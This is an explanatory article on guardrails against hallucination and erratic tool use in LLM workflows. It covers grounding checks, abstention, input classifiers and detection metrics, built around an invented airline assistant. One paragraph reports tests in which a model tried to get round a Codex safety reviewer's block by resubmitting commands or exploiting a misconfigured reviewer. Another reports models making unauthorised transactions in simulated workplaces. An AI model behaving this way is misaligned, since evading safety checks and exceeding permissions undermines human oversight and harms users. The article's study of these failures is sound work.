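# Guardrails against hallucination and unpredictable tool use in LLM workflows

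## What a guardrail is and what it is claimed to do

A guardrail is a check that developers place around a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It runs outside the main call to the model and can pass, block, change or send back a user's message, the model's answer, or the model's attempted use of a tool. Developers use guardrails to keep confidential data away from a model and to keep a chatbot on topic. They also use them to counter two well-known faults of language models, false statements and behavior that varies from one run to the next.

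Guardrails are usually part of an LLM workflow, a program that uses one or more model calls, document searches and tool calls to complete a task.

### An airline's support assistant

In an invented example, a customer asks an airline's support assistant to move a flight to Friday and wants to know the cost. The assistant's software searches the airline's policy documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. The model then either writes an answer or issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. This assistant has functions to look up, change and cancel a booking. A tool call is only text, such as the name of the cancel function followed by a booking reference. Ordinary software reads that text, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then writes an answer or issues another call.

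Now suppose the search finds last year's policy page, which lists a change fee of €50, but the airline now charges €75. An answer of €50 is grounded, meaning the source text supports it, but false. If the model answers €75 because it learned the figure in training, the answer is true but ungrounded. An answer of €20 is false and ungrounded. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls the two standards factuality (correctness about the world) and faithfulness (adherence to the input). A guardrail that compares the answer with the retrieved page can detect the €20 error but not the €50 one.

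In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) extend the term "hallucination" to erroneous operations at any stage of a system that reasons, uses tools and keeps a memory. They stress that an error at one stage can cause errors at later ones. For example, a model that garbles a booking reference at the first step may cancel the wrong passenger's flight at the third, then report the cancellation accurately. The researchers' definition is wide enough to include misreading a vague request. A narrower one is easier to test: a hallucination is content that a model states as fact, or acts on, that is false or has no support in the material it was given.

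### Instructions, training and evaluations

The airline could write in the prompt that the model must ask the customer before it cancels anything. That is an instruction, and it works only as far as the model follows it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports tests of a similar instruction. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplace software, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, and ran the tests with and without a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made the tests deliberately hard, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that the instruction reduced unauthorised transactions without eliminating them.

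A guardrail would enforce the rule in code, so the cancel function would not run until the customer had pressed a confirmation button, whatever the model wrote.

Training changes the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions, and Astra had fewer unauthorised transactions without the written policy (6.8%) than Sol had with it (7.4%). The comparison is loose because the two models also differ in many other ways. An airline that buys access to a model usually has little control over how it was trained.

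An evaluation measures a system on test cases and does not affect live conversations. Sometimes an evaluation and a guardrail differ only in when the check is run. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, that compares every document a model produces with its sources. The model gets no credit for a task if its document contains a material hallucination. The same comparison would be a guardrail if a law firm ran it before the document reached a client.

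### Where a check sits and what it can do

A check can sit at four points in a workflow.

| Place | What the check receives | A case from the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message, before the model gets it | A question about another airline's baggage rules |
| Retrieved text | Documents and tool results, before the model gets them | A policy page past its expiry date |
| Answer | The model's reply, before the customer gets it | A fee that appears in none of the retrieved passages |
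| Tool call | The function name and its arguments, before the function runs | A request to cancel a booking that belongs to someone else |

Commercial products follow this plan closely. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio*, the documentation for a workflow-building tool, lists checks before a message goes to the model, after the model responds, before a tool runs and after a tool returns data. Their listed purposes are to block prompt injection (text crafted to hijack the model), filter keywords, hide personal data and keep to permitted topics. None of the listed purposes is to test whether an answer is correct, but customers can add such a test with custom code.

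The check may be a few lines of ordinary software, as with the expiry date. It may also be a small model trained for the purpose, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to assess another model's output. A check that allows or refuses a tool call according to the organisation's written rules is called a policy gate.

When a check flags an item, the program has five main options. It can block the item and return an error. It can retry by sending the item back to the model, with or without a note on what was wrong. It can repair the item, for instance by replacing the wrong fee with the one in the database. Cloudera's masking, which swaps personal data for a placeholder, is a simple repair. The program can also use a fallback, which is a prepared answer such as a link to the fare rules, or pass the case to a person. Some of these options amount to abstention, which means declining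 to answer or act because the information is missing or too uncertain.

A model often carries on after a guardrail blocks one of its actions, and it may try to get round the block. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it judges unsafe, with a message telling the first model not to attempt anything similar. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, nearly always by resubmitting much the same command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts.

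### Counting hits and false alarms

Recall, the false-positive rate and precision measure how well a check detects errors. In an invented example, the airline collects 1,000 of its assistant's answers, has staff mark each as good or hallucinated, and then runs a check on them.

| | Hallucinated answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
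| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, here 80 of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the flagged items are therefore good, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%, and precision would be lower still if errors were rarer.

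Most checks score each answer and flag those above a threshold that the airline sets. With a stricter threshold, the same check might flag 90 of the hallucinated answers and 180 of the good ones. Recall would rise to 90% and the false-positive rate to 20%, while precision would fall to 33%. If a vendor quotes recall without the false-positive rate, buyers can't tell how good the check is, because a check that flags every answer also has a recall of 100%.

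### How often current models fabricate

How many errors a guardrail has to catch depends on the model behind it. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall across fields such as law, health and software, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates in late 2026, at 4%. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers when it should have declined to answer.

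Users care more about how often a model gives a wrong answer, which can be very different from its hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards correct answers, deducts for wrong ones and ignores refusals, so the two figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Only about 21 responses per 100 were not correct, so the implied hallucination rate is more than half. A low rate doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%.

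Models have improved quickly over the past year. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the net measure, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The company has since made the benchmark harder by removing questions that had become too easy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates on the earlier question set of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort.

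OpenAI's own test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It counts both new errors and repetitions of the reported one, and OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. In October, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* announced a significant step up in factuality for a smaller model. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, a news article by Blake (2026), reported that factual errors fell from 53.6% to 16.7% on the company's benchmarks at low reasoning effort. Blake's claim that 16.7% is the floor for what businesses will meet in practice seems doubtful. If the benchmark resembles the one for Astra, OpenAI picked the conversations because earlier models had failed on them, and the company warns that error rates on such a set should be much higher than in normal use.

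None of these figures is an estimate for the airline. Its assistant is given the fare rules, which removes some causes of error and adds others, such as an outdated page.

### Why models still fabricate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace fabrication to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the statistical distribution of a large body of text. The paper compares producing valid statements with an easier job, which is sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors. Any language model can do the sorting after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let e be the share of the model's output that is wrong and m the share of the mixture that this rule sorts wrongly. Then

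e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration that the team argues is small after pretraining. Birthdays show what the formula implies. They follow no pattern, so nobody can sort unfamiliar ones and m is large; each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Errors then follow even from training data that contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the team expects a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

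Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one half. Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

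Cossio makes the stronger claim that external safeguards are indispensable, based on a theorem that for every computable language model there is some computable set of right answers on which it will err. But the theorem allows exactly one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as an error unless it happens to be that output. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always abstains makes no errors. The theorem also gives no reason to favour guardrails as such, because a model and a guardrail together are another computable program, to which the theorem still applies. A guardrail can, however, add information that the model lacked, such as today's fee, or make the system decline more readily.

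The mathematics also does not settle whether a hallucination is a false statement or an unsupported one. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as anything that belongs to the distribution of the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The earlier framework therefore covers unsupported statements, while the 2025 paper also covers false ones, assuming that the training data contain no errors.

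### The claim and its four premises

The common claim about guardrails is that they make a workflow more truthful and more predictable. Blake, for example, writes that businesses now have "measurable, layered control over hallucination". Predictable here means that repeated runs of a task turn out alike. Researchers often express this as pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on the same task in all of k separate runs. Cloudera promises that its guardrails apply consistently in every execution, which is a weaker claim than predictability because a check can run every time while the workflow's outcome still varies between runs.

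For the claim to hold, four premises have to be true of the workflow in question.

1. *The check can see the errors that the workflow makes.* The airline's comparison of answers with retrieved text has no access to the new fee of €75. However good the comparison is, customers who get last year's page will get last year's price.

2. *It catches many of them and seldom flags good output.* Both halves count. With the stricter threshold in the example above, one good answer in five would go to a retry, a fallback or a member of staff.

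3. *What follows a flag is better than what it replaces.* A retry may yield a second invention in place of the first. A standard reply with a link to the fare rules contains no falsehood, and it is a poor exchange for a correct answer that the check flagged by mistake.

4. *Test results carry over to real use.* A check that does well on 1,000 collected answers may do worse on next month's customers, or after the airline switches to another model. Readers of published scores often cannot judge this for themselves. Fortune (2026) quoted a disclaimer on OpenAI's launch post for Astra that its scores are the maximum at any level of effort, and reported the view of two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. An airline that runs the model at a cheaper setting would be relying on a score from conditions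 it does not share.

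## Input checks for questions the system cannot answer

A model cannot correctly answer some questions, for example when the airline's documents don't cover the matter or a customer asks about a discount that doesn't exist. The model may then decline, or it may write something false or unsupported. An input check catches such questions before the model answers, so the airline's software can send a standard reply, ask for a missing detail or search for more documents.

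Input checks are most useful in front of models that seldom decline questions they cannot answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have no available answer, and that the model declines 60 of these and invents answers to the other 40. A check with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% would prevent about 32 invented answers, but it would also block 45 of the 900 answerable questions. If a newer model invented answers to only 10 of the 100, the same check would prevent about 8 invented answers and still block 45 answerable questions.

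### Out-of-scope questions

A customer may ask the airline's assistant about another carrier's baggage rules. The airline's documents do not cover these, so any figure in the answer would be unsupported. An off-topic classifier, a model trained to label each message as on or off topic, can block the question.

To train a classifier, developers need examples of both ordinary and off-topic queries, but they usually have far more ordinary ones. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used a four-step method to write the missing examples with language models for a JPMorgan Chase chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product.

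1. One model, the generator, receives real queries and a written definition of the permitted topic. It writes off-topic queries that resemble the real ones.
2. A second model, the discriminator, receives a real query and a generated one, picks out the generated one and gives its reasons. It does not judge whether either query is off topic.
3. An optimiser uses those reasons to rewrite the generator's prompt, so that the next queries are harder to tell from real ones.
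4. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or when rewriting no longer helps, and the generator writes the final set.

The team then trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, on 250 real on-topic queries and 250 generated off-topic ones. The loop matters because the classifier could otherwise learn to recognise generated queries by their style and miss off-topic queries from real customers. When the team skipped the loop and used queries from a single pass of the generator, the classifier performed much worse.

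The test set held 200 real queries, 46 of them off topic. The classifier labelled 76% correctly, slightly below the 77% from passing every query. Macro F1 is a fairer measure, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights the two classes equally. The classifier scored 0.66, compared with 0.44 for passing every query. Its accuracy and macro F1 imply that it flagged about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries (48% recall) and about 24 of the 154 on-topic ones (a 16% false-positive rate).

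GPT-5.2, working from a prompt, did far worse. Judging by its scores, it caught only about 2 of the 46 and wrongly flagged about 12 good queries. This may just be because the prompt, which another language model wrote, described the topic badly. The *Fence* method reached a macro F1 of 0.92 on prompt injections, probably because attacks have more recognisable wording than questions that fall just outside a bank's chosen topic.

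### False premises

Another customer asks how to claim the student discount on the change fee. The airline has no student discount, so any instructions would be false, but a scope classifier would pass the question because it is on topic. A check for false premises has to extract what the question takes for granted and look it up. That is easy if the airline keeps a complete list of its discounts, since a discount missing from the list doesn't exist. It is much harder for open-ended facts, where a missing entry may only mean that the source is incomplete. Developers can also wait until the model has responded and compare several sampled answers, as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit does.

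Models often accept a false premise even when they have the knowledge to reject it. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models such as GPT-4 consistently complied with requests that would produce false medical information.

In one study, adding a caution to the prompt reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, gave six models 300 simulated clinical cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin". They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail, which happened in 66% of outputs on average without the caution and 44% with it. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*, the caution told the model to use only clinically validated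 information and to acknowledge uncertainty. For GPT-4o, the best performer, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero made no significant difference.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, a follow-up on GPT-5, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that a short mitigation prompt reduced the rate from 65% to 7.67%. But every case in the first study contained something invented, so that study can't show how often such a prompt makes a model doubt a genuine test.

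An instruction is also a weaker control than an external check. With cautions of this kind, the error rate was still 44% across six models and about 8% in GPT-5, so a hospital that switches models cannot assume that a caution will work as well in the new one. An external check could compare every test named in a question with the laboratory's catalogue. It would block a question about "serum neurostatin" whichever model the hospital used, but it would also block a question in which a doctor had misspelled the name of a real test.

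### Ambiguous requests

If a customer with two upcoming bookings writes, "Move my flight to Friday," a model that picks one without asking may well change the wrong flight. Ordinary software can catch this by counting the customer's upcoming bookings and, if there is more than one, asking which they mean. When the wording itself is vague, the check usually needs a language model.

A missing detail can also make a question unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight. A good reply asks for it, while a bare "I can't answer that" doesn't help the owner. Few tests reward a model for asking rather than just refusing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) points out that earlier abstention benchmarks lack the annotations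 needed to score what a model says after it refuses.

### Documents that do not contain the answer

When a customer asks about group fees, the airline's search may return a page about change fees that never mentions group bookings. The page is relevant but doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test than relevance. A question has sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in the documents provided.

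*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the test with a question about the "Page Not Found" error, code 404. The question is which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the code is named after. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, but one that explains what causes 404 errors is not, even though it is on the right subject.

Because the definition does not mention the correct answer, software can apply it before the model writes anything. Joren's team used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, with written instructions and one worked example. Its verdicts matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. However, a plausible answer can still be false, so last year's policy page would pass this test for a question about the change fee.

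Documents that lack the information needed to answer a question can make a model more likely to invent an answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, one of Google's smaller models, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure seems to cover only questions whose documents were insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the documents may not explain the whole increase.

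Larger models also declined less often once they had documents. The share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of the fall is welcome, because the documents also let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the documents were insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may raise a model's confidence. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) note in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that longer contexts also bring in more irrelevant material, which degrades the answers.

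Refusing every question with insufficient context would block many correct answers. The leading models in the study still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, sometimes by supplying the missing fact from training and sometimes by guessing right on a yes-or-no question. At those rates, the airline would lose between 70 and 124 correct answers if it blocked 200 such questions, though it might not mind losing the lucky guesses.

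Under a less drastic rule, the system combines the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and declines to answer only when the combined score falls below a threshold. In the best cases, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by about 10% over using confidence alone. For Gemma on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, adding the sufficiency label did not improve accuracy.

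The system can also search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a sufficiency check examines the retrieved passages and a rough draft of the answer, then identifies what is missing. In one example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds nothing on allergies. The check flags the gap, and the system searches the records again for "rashes". The product answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections. It also has separate steps for planning and for rewriting searches, and the published comparison with ordinary retrieval does not isolate the check's effect.

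### How often models decline without a check

*AbstentionBench* tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions by themselves. It covers 20 datasets and more than 35,000 such questions, and it counts "I don't know", caveats and partial answers as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models on it and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details.

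Larger models did little better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing detail, even when they expressed doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with no significant loss of precision.

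*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on parts of the same benchmark. Precision in the table is the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted.

| Kind of question | GPT-5.2: recall / precision | Claude Sonnet 4.5: recall / precision | Gemini 3: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 59% / 74% | 56% / 83% | 67% / 88% |
| Missing detail | 68% / 100% | 62% / 100% | 62% / 100% |
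| Unclear intent | 84% / 88% | 100% / 79% | 96% / 98% |
| Answer changed since training | 36% / 77% | 73% / 77% | 20% / 100% |

The models missed at least a third of the false premises, and 12% to 26% of their abstentions on that set were unwarranted. Differences between the models on that set mean little, because the recall and precision scores together imply a sample of only 54 questions with a false premise. All three models now have successors. The low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models on factual recall suggest that some newer models decline to answer more readily, at least on that kind of question.

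A model with tools that fails to decline a request may cancel a booking by mistake as well as say something false. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured how often agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) held back when they should have. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, about 60%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each averaged about 53%. Gemini's rate varied from 33% to 97% across eight kinds of situation, so an airline would learn little about its own cases from the average.

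### A clear question with a documented answer

A couple with a baby want to move both legs of a return trip to the following week. The current policy page charges €75 per passenger for each leg and nothing for infants. The right total is €300, but the model answers €150. All four kinds of input check would correctly pass the question, because it is on topic, assumes nothing false, refers to a single booking and can be answered from the page.

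Joren and colleagues found many errors of this sort. Even with sufficient context, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined. In some cases the source disagreed with the benchmark's answer key. In others the model failed to combine facts from several places or to do the arithmetic, which better retrieval would not have fixed.

If the airline blocked every question that needs arithmetic because the model often gets it wrong, it would also refuse questions the model would answer correctly, since nothing in a question shows which ones those are. The €150 appears only in the answer, so only a check on the answer can catch it.

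## Output checks against documents and written rules

An output check compares the model's answer with either a document or a set of formal-logic rules that the airline trusts. Developers call a check against a document a grounding check.

### How a grounding check works

Suppose the assistant tells the couple with the baby, "You can change both flights online. The change will cost €150 in total. There is no fee for your baby." A typical grounding check has six steps.

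1. *Fetch the source.* The software takes the passages that the model received, or runs a new search of the airline's documents.
2. *Split the answer.* It cuts the reply into its three sentences, or into smaller claims.
3. *Compare.* A second model compares each claim with the source.
4. *Score.* Each claim gets a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the source supports it. The software may combine these into one score for the whole reply.
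5. *Apply the threshold.* A claim or reply that scores below the threshold counts as ungrounded.
6. *Act.* The software blocks the reply, sends it back to the model or takes another of the options open to a guardrail.

Splitting sentences into smaller claims before checking them seems to add little accuracy. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used GPT-4 to check about 13,000 claims against documents, first as whole sentences and then split into separate facts, typically two to four per sentence. Splitting raised balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and roughly doubled the cost, from $107 to $212. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that pass and the share of unsupported claims that are flagged, so random guessing gives 50%. Splitting does help show which part of a sentence is wrong.

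A sentence can also be unclear outside the reply. For example, nobody can check "It costs €150" without knowing what "it" is. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to stand alone, but accuracy did not improve, perhaps because the document usually made the subject clear. They still expect rewriting to matter when the software has to search for the right document first.

### Entailment models

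A source entails a claim if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. An entailment model is a small language model trained on pairs of sources and claims, each labeled by whether the source supports the claim.

AlignScore is one of the best-known tools for checking an answer against its source. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains that AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every sentence of the answer against every chunk. It then averages the best score for each sentence to get a score for the whole answer.

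The average can hide an error. If two sentences in the reply to the couple score 0.98 and the one with the €150 scores 0.20, the average is 0.72, which would pass at the 0.7 threshold that NVIDIA found to work best with AlignScore. Chunks cause a different problem, because the correct total of €300 depends on both the fee and the exemption for infants. If these are in different chunks, neither chunk supports the total by itself.

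Tang and colleagues designed MiniCheck's training data to teach a model to combine facts. First, GPT-3.5 split a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when read together, and then a document containing all of these sentences. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 wrote the document again with one sentence missing. The two documents are nearly alike, so a model that only looks for shared words will fail on one of them. A second method began with real documents and removed their sentences one at a time.

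The largest of the three MiniCheck models in the 2024 paper has 770 million parameters and reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking the whole test set with it cost $0.24. The low price matters because even a short reply can need many comparisons. The team counted 26 to 41 facts in a biography of 110 to 150 words, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

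Vectara's HHEM is another small scoring model. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) used it in the usual way, classifying a response as a hallucination if its score fell below a threshold. Patronus AI's Lynx is much larger. According to *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), Patronus built it from Llama 3 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Lynx writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict of PASS or FAIL. Under its instructions, an answer must not contradict the document or add anything to it.

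### LLM judges

Developers can also prompt a general-purpose model to make the comparison. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit includes such a judge, described in the company's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*. The judge is a model prompted to answer yes or no using only the evidence provided. The software turns the answer into a score between 0 and 1 and refuses to respond if the score is below 0.5. Because the judge answers only yes or no, moving the threshold would have little effect, and a developer who wanted a stricter check would have to rewrite the prompt.

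Sometimes the judge produces no usable verdict. NVIDIA's check gives a score of 0 if the model runs out of tokens before it answers, so the software blocks the reply. If the judge's output is malformed, OpenAI's hallucination check returns "not flagged" with an error message, and the reply goes through unless the developer handles the error. An airline that used OpenAI's check would need to count these errors, or it might mistake a broken check for good answers.

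NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports that the company tested both approaches in November 2023 on 100 grounded answers and 100 invented wrong ones. The larger AlignScore model classified 88.5% correctly and took 46 milliseconds per fact, while GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge classified 82.5% correctly and took 435 milliseconds.

A newer method uses a language model's internal activity to check an answer, rather than prompting the model for a verdict. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) runs the source, the question and the answer through an "observer" model once. The method averages the activity in one of the observer's middle layers over the words of the answer, and a simple statistical classifier turns that average into a score. The observer can be a different model from the one that wrote the answer, so the method also works with commercial models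 whose internals are secret.

The team measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Asking the same observer directly scored at least 0.166 lower than the classifier in all four models the team tried. The models' internal activity evidently contained information about grounding that was missing from their stated verdicts.

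### Whole answers and single claims

Some checks give one verdict on the whole answer, while others judge each claim and flag the answer if any claim fails. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single label is of limited use because it doesn't locate or explain the error. Separate verdicts let the software act on only the faulty claim. For instance, the system in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps each claim whose estimated probability of support is at least 0.50 and removes or replaces the rest.

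Separate verdicts also produce more false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly flags 5% of good claims, independently of one another. The probability that it flags an answer made up of n good claims is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 5% for one claim and 40% for ten.

A test at Amazon, reported by An, Bayless and colleagues in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, showed the same trade-off. It compared several ways of checking answers about written policies, two of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge with prompts from the FACTS Grounding benchmark. When the judge assessed each response as a whole, it flagged 51% of the bad answers and 12% of the good ones. Assessing responses piece by piece raised those figures to 85% and 29%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 75.5% for the whole-response check and 75.3% for the stricter piece-by-piece check.

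*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) proposes comparing each claim with overlapping chunks of the source, then with the full source, using the first result as a guide. The second comparison can bring together details that chunking separates, such as a fee and an exemption that are pages apart.

### Amazon's bank-fees example

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a grounding check as part of its Bedrock service. *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (AWS, 2024) demonstrates the check on a list of bank fees: nothing to open a checking account, $10 a month to maintain it, 1% for international transfers, nothing for domestic transfers, and 23.99% for late credit card payments.

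The check gives each answer two scores. The grounding score measures how well the source supports the answer, with a threshold of 0.85 in the demonstration. The relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question, with a threshold of 0.5. An answer has to reach both thresholds.

| Question | The model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What are the fees for a checking account? | The fees in the list | Passes |
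| What is the transaction charge for a credit card? | A charge that the list does not support | Blocked, grounding below 0.85 |
| What are the transaction charges for a checking account? | The monthly fee | Blocked, relevance below 0.5 |

In the credit card example in AWS's documentation, a plausible but wrong answer gives the transaction charge as 23.99%. That number is in the source, but it applies to late payments. A check that only searched the source for the number would have passed the answer.

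The last case shows why a grounding score is insufficient by itself, since the monthly fee was correct and did not answer the question. It also shows a cost of blocking. The list gives the charges for domestic and international transfers, which is probably what the customer wanted, but the customer gets a standard message instead. (AWS also advertises that its guardrails filter over 75% of hallucinated responses, without giving a false-positive rate.)

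AWS's grounding check now comes in two tiers, according to *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. In the Classic tier, which is the default, anything in the answer that the source does not state lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation, and AWS says it gives more consistent scores to answers that differ only in wording.

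The couple's fare change is hard to check in both tiers. The policy page states neither €150 nor €300, so either total would lower the score in the Classic tier, even though €300 is correct. A check that allows inference has to calculate 2 × 2 × €75 to identify the correct total, and it may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. The airline could avoid this by having the assistant quote the fee per passenger and ordinary software calculate the total.

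The two tiers can also score the same answer differently, so AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds before switching. It suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational uses of the Standard tier.

### OpenAI's test of its own check

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check in which a judge model runs its own search of the customer's stored documents for evidence on the claims in an answer. The model flags claims that the documents contradict or do not support, and ignores opinions and questions. It also outputs a confidence score, for which OpenAI suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7.

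OpenAI's threshold is the minimum confidence needed to flag an answer, so raising it lets more answers through, while raising Amazon's blocks more because it is the minimum score an answer needs to pass. A developer who copied a setting from one product to the other could loosen the check while meaning to tighten it.

OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, using 15 financial filings as the source, five from each company. The filings contradicted or did not support 150 of the statements. The other 150 were supported or contained no factual claim that needed checking. OpenAI then repeated the test with a smaller store of three filings and with two larger stores that contained thousands of kilobytes of other financial documents.

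| Judge model | AUROC, 1 MB store | 3 MB (the 15 filings) | 11 MB | 105 MB | Precision at 90% recall, 3 MB | Median delay, 3 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.866 | 69% | 34 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.909 | 81% | 23 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.907 | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.837 | 79% | 7 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.914 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.802 | 79% | 7 s |

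Three of the four models became less accurate as the store grew. OpenAI says this is because a larger store holds more irrelevant documents, and the search finds passages that are similar in meaning but may not bear on the claim. GPT-5 had its best score with the largest store, while the default model's score fell the most of the four. These figures don't support OpenAI's summary, which describes GPT-5 as dropping significantly at larger scales and the default model as relatively stable.

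The precision figures are higher than they would be in normal use because half the statements were bad. At 90% recall, the default model's 79% precision implies that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the good statements. If the airline ran the same check on 1,000 answers of which 100 were hallucinated, it would catch about 90 of them but also flag more than 200 good ones, so precision would fall to about 30%.

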